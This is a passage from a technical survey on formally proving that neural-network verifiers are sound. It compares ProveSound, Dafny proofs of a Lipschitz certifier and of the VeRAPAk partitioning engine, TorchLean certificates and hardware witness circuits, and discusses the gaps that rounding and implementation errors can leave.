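Z3 searches for numbers with $l \le p \le u$ and $c = \max(0, p)$ that violate this inequality. None exist because if $p$ is negative, $c$ is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. Otherwise $c = p$, and the right-hand side exceeds $p$ by $l(p - u)/(u - l)$, which is never negative because $l < 0$ and $p \le u$. The query has four unknowns regardless of the network's size.

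If a programmer forgot the constant term and wrote $c \le up/(u - l)$, Z3 could return $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $p = 1$. The faulty bound is then 0.5, but the neuron outputs 1.

ProveSound needs the user's help to verify loops. DeepPoly, for example, computes $l$ by back-substitution, a loop that replaces the neurons in an expression with their own bounds, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. The number of rounds depends on the network, so ProveSound cannot just run the loop. The user supplies an invariant, such as "this expression never exceeds the neuron's value", and ProveSound checks that it holds at the start and that each round preserves it. ProveSound may fail to prove a sound method if the invariant is too weak or if a transformer calls an external solver. For methods without loops or external solvers, the procedure is complete.

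The guarantee for "every network" limits layer width and the length of the expressions, but not the number of layers. For linear layers, Singh and colleagues used a limit of 2,048 neurons in their main tests and raised it to 8,192 in a scaling test, which allows more than 64 million weights per layer. For pooling operations, the limit was 10 inputs.

#### What ProveSound verified

The table shows how many seconds Z3 took to verify some of the transformers. A dash means there was no such transformer to test.

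| Method | ReLU | Linear layer | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.5 | 540.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 889.6 | 196.7 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 854.5 | 364.9 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 330.0 | 376.2 |
| Vegas, backward pass | 0.6 | 25.4 | – |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | – | 10.6 |

The slowest proof took just under 15 minutes, and nobody has to repeat it for a new network or query. By comparison, checking a single minimised Marabou proof on the CORA benchmark took about six minutes on average. Singh and colleagues also inserted random bugs into the transformers, and ProveSound detected them, taking half an hour in the slowest case.

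This approach is particularly useful when developers modify a method, because the original pen-and-paper proof doesn't cover the changes. For example, they may stop back-substitution two layers back instead of continuing to the input, or reuse stored bounds to save time. ProveSound verified one variant of DeepPoly with each of these shortcuts, as well as transformers for five activation functions that existing verifiers did not support. Verifying each new activation function took less than six seconds per method.

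One proof can also cover a family of transformers. For a ReLU neuron that may be active or inactive, $c \ge \alpha p$ is a valid lower bound for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier α-CROWN searches for the $\alpha$ that gives the best final bound. If the family has been proved sound, the bounds will be correct even if this search has bugs, provided the chosen $\alpha$ stays in range.

A language model can also write the transformer, since the soundness proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) have a language model propose transformers in ConstraintFlow. A second model repairs syntax errors, and ProveSound either proves the result sound or returns a counterexample. A cost function measures how far each failed attempt is from being sound, and the language model starts its next attempt from the best one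 so far. Their main example is HardSigmoid, which approximates the sigmoid with three straight lines. They state that no globally sound DeepPoly transformer for it existed, but the ProveSound paper had already reported verifying one.

#### Limits of ProveSound

ProveSound leaves out sigmoid and tanh because checking whether an abstract transformer for them is sound may be undecidable. Its proofs use real numbers, so they do not cover rounding in the verifier or the network. It proves that bounds are valid, but not that a search over many cases is complete.

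The definition of each operation must also be correct. The ProveSound paper prints HardSwish, one of the five new activation functions, as $x \cdot \min(1, \min(0, (x+3)/6))$, which is 0 for every $x \ge -3$. The inner "min" should be "max". This looks like a typing error in the text, because the transformer in the paper is for the intended function. The same error in the definition given to Z3 would be more serious, because ProveSound would then check transformers against the wrong function.

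### Proving parts of a verifier in Dafny

ProveSound verifies a description of a method, whereas Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) verified a program in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. The program is a Lipschitz certifier that works with exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what the code must achieve and Z3 checks that it does. Murray later found false certificates from this kind of certifier, caused by rounding in the network.

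Their work shows how a reasonable-looking algorithm can be unsound. A Lipschitz certifier depends on the most each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Earlier certifiers estimated this by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures the stretch. Take a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Starting from $(0, 1)$, power iteration always returns 1, although the right answer is 3. A certifier that used 1 could certify safety at three times the justified distance. From most other starting points, the estimate approaches 3 from below, so it is still too small whenever the program stops. A sound certifier needs an upper bound, such as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

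When the program itself has been proved correct, no certificate needs checking after each run. But this certifier, like Murray's, covers only robustness.

#### The proof about VeRAPAk

A verifier that splits a query into cases needs a proof that the cases cover everything, because a counterexample could lie in a gap between them. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) provide one for VeRAPAk in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*. VeRAPAk divides the input set into boxes, passes each box to a verifier, and subdivides any box the verifier can't settle.

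VeRAPAk usually starts with the widest input and cuts its range into $d$ equal pieces, then cuts each piece along the next input. With $d = 4$, a rectangle 10 units wide and 8 high becomes 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2. The Dafny proof shows that cutting along $M$ inputs produces exactly $d^M$ boxes, that all of them lie inside the original box, that no two overlap except at their edges, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. If the original box has positive volume, the boxes leave no gap, because any gap between finitely many closed boxes would also have positive volume.

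These conditions guarantee much less if one input is fixed, as when a query holds one measurement constant. The original box then has volume 0, so the volumes add up no matter what the pieces cover. Any two pieces also count as disjoint, because the test only requires one input at which the upper end of one piece is no greater than the lower end of the other. Sixteen copies of the same small piece would satisfy all the conditions. VeRAPAk's algorithm doesn't produce such copies, and the proof of its inner loop also compares widths along the input being cut. But anyone relying on the overall contract alone would have to exclude fixed inputs or add a direct statement that the pieces cover the box.

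Davis and colleagues also prove that the loop ends. Real numbers can be halved forever, so the proof gives each box a limited number of further cuts. For an input of width $W$, the limit is

$$K = \left\lceil \log_d \frac{W}{2^{-149}} \right\rceil,$$

where $2^{-149}$ is the smallest positive number in single precision. For a width of 1 and $d = 2$, this allows 149 cuts along one input, which could in theory produce $2^{149}$ pieces. The proof therefore rules out an endless loop, but not an impractically long one. Some boxes may also remain unsettled when their limit runs out.

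The proof assumes that the verifier gives the right answer for each box. ProveSound could support this assumption for a verifier based on DeepPoly, such as ERAN, which VeRAPAk can use. Together, the two proofs would cover the bounds and the splitting. Someone would still have to connect a ConstraintFlow description to a Dafny model, and both to the code that runs.

#### Why a correct method can still be wrongly implemented

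The Dafny model has about 400 lines, about 100 of which describe the algorithm, and Z3 checks it in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. VeRAPAk itself is written in Python and uses floating-point numbers and NumPy, while the model uses real numbers and assumes that NumPy's sorting function is correct.

Floating-point rounding can leave a point out of every piece when an interval is cut. In single precision, $1$ and $1 + 2^{-23}$ are neighbours. In exact arithmetic, halving the interval between them gives two intervals that meet at $1 + 2^{-24}$, but single precision rounds that number to 1. VeRAPAk's algorithm computes each piece's lower end from the original lower end and then adds the width, so in single precision both pieces become $[1, 1]$ and neither contains $1 + 2^{-23}$. The limit on cuts does not prevent this, because it is based on the spacing of numbers near zero and still allows 126 cuts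 for this interval.

Davis and colleagues compared the Python code with the model by running each function on 100,000 randomly generated boxes and testing the conditions from the Dafny proof. They found no violations. But the tests have to tolerate rounding, so they allow relative differences of up to 0.0001, and a gap as small as the one above would pass.

Code can also differ from a proved method because of ordinary programming mistakes, such as the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA. ProveSound would not have found that bug by checking a correct ConstraintFlow description. Generating the code from the verified description would help, and Gu and colleagues mention a compiler that does this for ConstraintFlow, but the compiler would then be part of the trusted base.

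A per-run certificate does guard against such mistakes, because the Imandra checker can reject a faulty Marabou proof whether the fault came from the method, the code or the processor.

Per-run certificates and proofs about methods share a technique: recording information that saves the checker a search. Davis and colleagues had to prove that each new box lies inside some older box. Z3's search for the right older box became too slow, so they made the model record which box each new one came from. Z3 then had only one pair to compare. The hints in an LRAT proof save work for its checker in the same way.

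### Giving every tool the same network

*TorchLean* defines the network once, as a graph $G$ in Lean. The graph lists operations in order, each using only earlier results, and $[\![G]\!]$ is the function it computes. The same graph can run on real numbers for a proof, on intervals to compute bounds, or on floating-point numbers to produce an output.

A certificate $C$ for a property $\Phi$ then has a simple purpose:

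$$\mathrm{check}(G, \Phi, C) = \mathrm{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi([\![G]\!]).$$

The conclusion is about the graph alone, whichever program found the certificate.

For interval bounds, the certificate contains an interval for each operation's result. The checker recomputes each interval from the intervals of the operations that feed into it, and the claimed interval must contain the recomputed one. A Lean proof shows that if every interval passes this check and the inputs lie in their intervals, then every value in the network lies in its interval. The proof goes through the graph in order, like the direct argument for CORA's abstraction.

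Property $\Phi$ follows from the output intervals. A digit classifier is robust, for example, if the lower bound on the correct digit's score is above the upper bound on every other score.

#### The MNIST test

The test used 30 robustness queries on digit classifiers, in the format of the verification competition. Each row gives the number of queries that a method proved safe:

| Method | Proved safe | Time (s) |
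|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 |
| CROWN bounds in Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 |
| CROWN bounds in Lean, with slopes from an outside optimiser | 6 of 30 | 14.21 |
| Outside α-CROWN on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 |
| Outside α-CROWN on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 |

Lean's own bounds are much weaker than the outside tool's. The results in the last two rows become guarantees in TorchLean only after its checker replays the bounds, so the checked result for now is 6 out of 30.

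Even those six answers depend on ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The replay used Lean's built-in double-precision numbers, whose arithmetic runs as compiled code. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, cannot reason about that code. So the six answers come from a checking program written in Lean, and the kernel has not verified them from start to finish. The program could accept a false claim if it rounded an upper bound down and the query had almost no margin.

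TorchLean also includes a model of single-precision arithmetic that Lean can reason about, but it runs slowly. In one experiment, part of a search for a safe controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in Python, a slowdown of about 80,000 times. Using ordinary floating point for the MNIST test is therefore understandable, although it weakens the result.

A simpler test used a network with a single linear layer to classify images of digits from 64 pixel values. The network was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 against changes of up to 0.02 per input. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

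#### What TorchLean proves

The strongest results concern the graph itself. Lean contains a definition of the graph's exact meaning, and proofs that interval certificates are sound and that the graph's gradient calculation is correct. It also contains a proof that basic arithmetic in the single-precision model gives the exact result, rounded, as long as the result doesn't overflow.

Other parts have only partial proofs. The rules for CROWN bounds have proofs for some operations, but other operations use looser bounds or are unsupported. Users write their networks in a richer language than the graph, and the translation into the graph has a proof only for a restricted class of programs.

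Several links remain assumptions. A Python script converts the competition's network and property files into a form that Lean can read, and an error there would give Lean the wrong graph. The proofs also don't cover the GPU code or the relation between the single-precision model and any particular processor. TorchLean can state such a relation as an explicit condition of a theorem, so readers can see what the result depends on.

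This approach works best when someone defines and trains the network in TorchLean from the start, because the check then needs no import step. It would also suit a combined proof, because both $f$ and $\hat f$ could be graphs, with the bias intervals as extra inputs, and the joining rule would become an ordinary Lean theorem about the two. That theorem would not apply to a proof about the wrong $\hat f$. But someone would first have to add a check for Farkas vectors and a proof that CORA's abstraction covers the original network.

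### Folding all steps into one witness

Hardware engineers have a similar problem. A hardware model checker proves that a circuit never reaches a bad state, but it often simplifies the circuit first, so its proof is about the simplified circuit. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a single certificate that covers both the simplification and the model checker's search. The certificate is another circuit, called a witness circuit, whose safety is easy to check and implies the safety of the original.

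The evidence inside it is an inductive invariant. This is a condition that holds when the circuit starts, stays true after every step, and rules out bad states. A made-up circuit with three latches, each of which stores one bit, shows how it works. They start at $a = 0$, $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, and at each step they change to

$$c' = \neg c, \qquad d' = c, \qquad a' = a \vee (c \wedge d).$$

The claim that $a$ is always 0 is true, but it is not an inductive invariant, because the state $a = 0$, $c = d = 1$ satisfies it and leads to $a = 1$. The circuit never reaches that state, but the claim alone doesn't exclude it.

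Phase abstraction uses the fact that $c$ alternates between 0 and 1, as a clock does. It combines two steps into one, so the value of $c$ in each half is known. Here $d$ is always the opposite of $c$, so $c \wedge d$ is 0 in both halves and nothing can change $a$. The simplified circuit needs only the latch $a$, and its proof is trivial.

To carry the proof back, the witness keeps all three latches and uses the stronger condition "$a = 0$ and $c \ne d$". A SAT solver confirms three facts by failing to find an exception:

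1. The starting state satisfies the condition.
2. Every step from a state that satisfies the condition leads to another such state. If $c \ne d$, then $c \wedge d = 0$, so $a$ stays 0. The new values $\neg c$ and $c$ differ again.
3. The condition implies the original claim.

The checker needs no information about the phase abstraction. The main advantage of this approach is that the same three checks also work for other simplifications.

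#### The simulation relation

A witness circuit may need latches that the original doesn't have, for example to remember earlier states. The checker must then confirm that the witness simulates the original. Every starting state of the original must extend to a starting state of the witness, and every step of the original must extend to a step of the witness in which the shared latches have the same values. Otherwise the witness could be safe only because it leaves out some of the original's behaviour.

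Checking that every state has an extension is generally harder than solving a SAT problem. The check becomes simpler if formulas without circular dependencies determine the extra latches, because the formulas then compute an extension for every state. The checker then only has to confirm that the shared latches start and change in the same way in both circuits, which a SAT solver can do.

*Towards Compositional Hardware Model Checking Certification* (Yu, Froleyks and colleagues, 2023) covers temporal decomposition. Some latches change only during the first few steps and then keep their values. A model checker can examine those steps separately and treat the latches as constants afterwards. A witness for the whole run has to cover both stages, and its condition can be that the circuit is either in one of its early states, all of which are safe, or in the later stage, where the simplified circuit's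 invariant holds.

For phase abstraction, Froleyks and colleagues report that certification added only a fraction of the model-checking time.

#### A single proof for a neural network

The idea carries over well to CORA's abstraction. In the abstract network, an extra input $p_j$ stands for what the deleted neurons contribute to neuron $j$. In the original network, this contribution is $\sum_i w_{ji} h_i$ over the deleted neurons $i$, plus the fixed bias. A program could therefore turn a Marabou proof about $\hat f$ into one about $f$:

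1. Start from the constraints of $f$, including those for the deleted neurons.
2. Add lemmas that prove the bounds on the deleted neurons.
3. Keep the case splits and the Farkas vectors, with a 0 in each vector for every new equation.

The old vectors still lead to contradictions. Any terms $c_j p_j$ in a combined expression now become sums of the deleted neurons' values. The old proof used the total of these sums' separate largest values. The largest value of all the sums together cannot exceed that total, so the result is still negative.

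In Case A of the worked example, the result is the direct proof about $f$. The original network has one more equation, $x - z_2 - 0.5k = 0$, so the vector $[0, 1]^\top$ becomes $[0, 0, 1]^\top$, and a lemma supplies the bound $h_2 \le 0.5$.

This folded proof would have no more leaves than the one about $\hat f$, so it would keep the main saving from abstraction. It wouldn't mention $\hat f$, so there would be no risk that the two proofs are about different abstract networks. For an ACAS Xu network, the bounds on all 300 hidden neurons would add at most about 600 lemmas, while even a minimised proof has about 53,000 vectors. But the checker would have to work with the full network's equations at every leaf, and several queries could no longer share a separate over-approximation proof.

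Merging by maximum and minimum is harder to fold, because the merged neuron has no counterpart in $f$. The proof could define it as an additional neuron, much as a witness circuit can have additional latches. It would then need a rule that if one ReLU neuron's input is at least as large as another's, so is its output. Marabou's list has no rule that compares two neurons this way.

#### What does not carry over

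The hardware certificate can be short because a SAT solver does the rest of the checking. The solver searches for exceptions among finitely many combinations of bits, and mature tools can produce and check proofs of its answers. The corresponding check for a neural network involves real numbers and ReLUs, so it is another verification query. A certificate that leaves this check to a solver has the same weakness as NeuralSAT's short proofs, where the checker relies on Gurobi.

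A single pass through a feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so induction over time has no role. Bounds on each layer work similarly. They hold at the input, each layer preserves them, and they imply safety at the output. Induction becomes useful again if the network repeatedly controls a system, such as the car in the crosswind.

A circuit's bits are exact, whereas a proof about a real-number network still has to allow for rounding. A network that uses only integers of limited size could be written as a circuit, so hardware certificates would apply to it directly. But the circuit would contain a great many multiplications, which are hard for SAT solvers.

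### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What someone proves once | What a program checks on each run | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certificates joined together | That the checkers are sound, so far only in part | The over-approximation proof and the query proof | Both checkers, the construction of the query and the joining step |
| ProveSound | That each transformer is sound, up to a chosen layer width | Nothing | Z3, the definitions of the operations and the code that implements the method |
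| Verified Lipschitz certifier | That the certifier's code is sound for real-number networks | Nothing beyond the certifier's own test | Dafny, Z3 and the assumption that rounding in the network is harmless |
| VeRAPAk's Dafny proof | That the splitting ends and leaves no gaps | Nothing | Z3, the Python code, NumPy and the verifier that handles each box |
| TorchLean | The meaning of the graph, and the soundness of interval bounds and some CROWN bounds | The bounds for each operation and the final property | Lean, its built-in floating-point arithmetic and the script that imports the network |
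| Hardware witness circuit | That the checks imply the safety of the original circuit | The invariant and the simulation relation | The program that reads the circuit, and the SAT solver or the checker for its proofs |
| Folded proof for a neural network, not yet built | That an accepted proof tree implies safety | One proof tree for the original network | The proof checker and the construction of the query from the original network |
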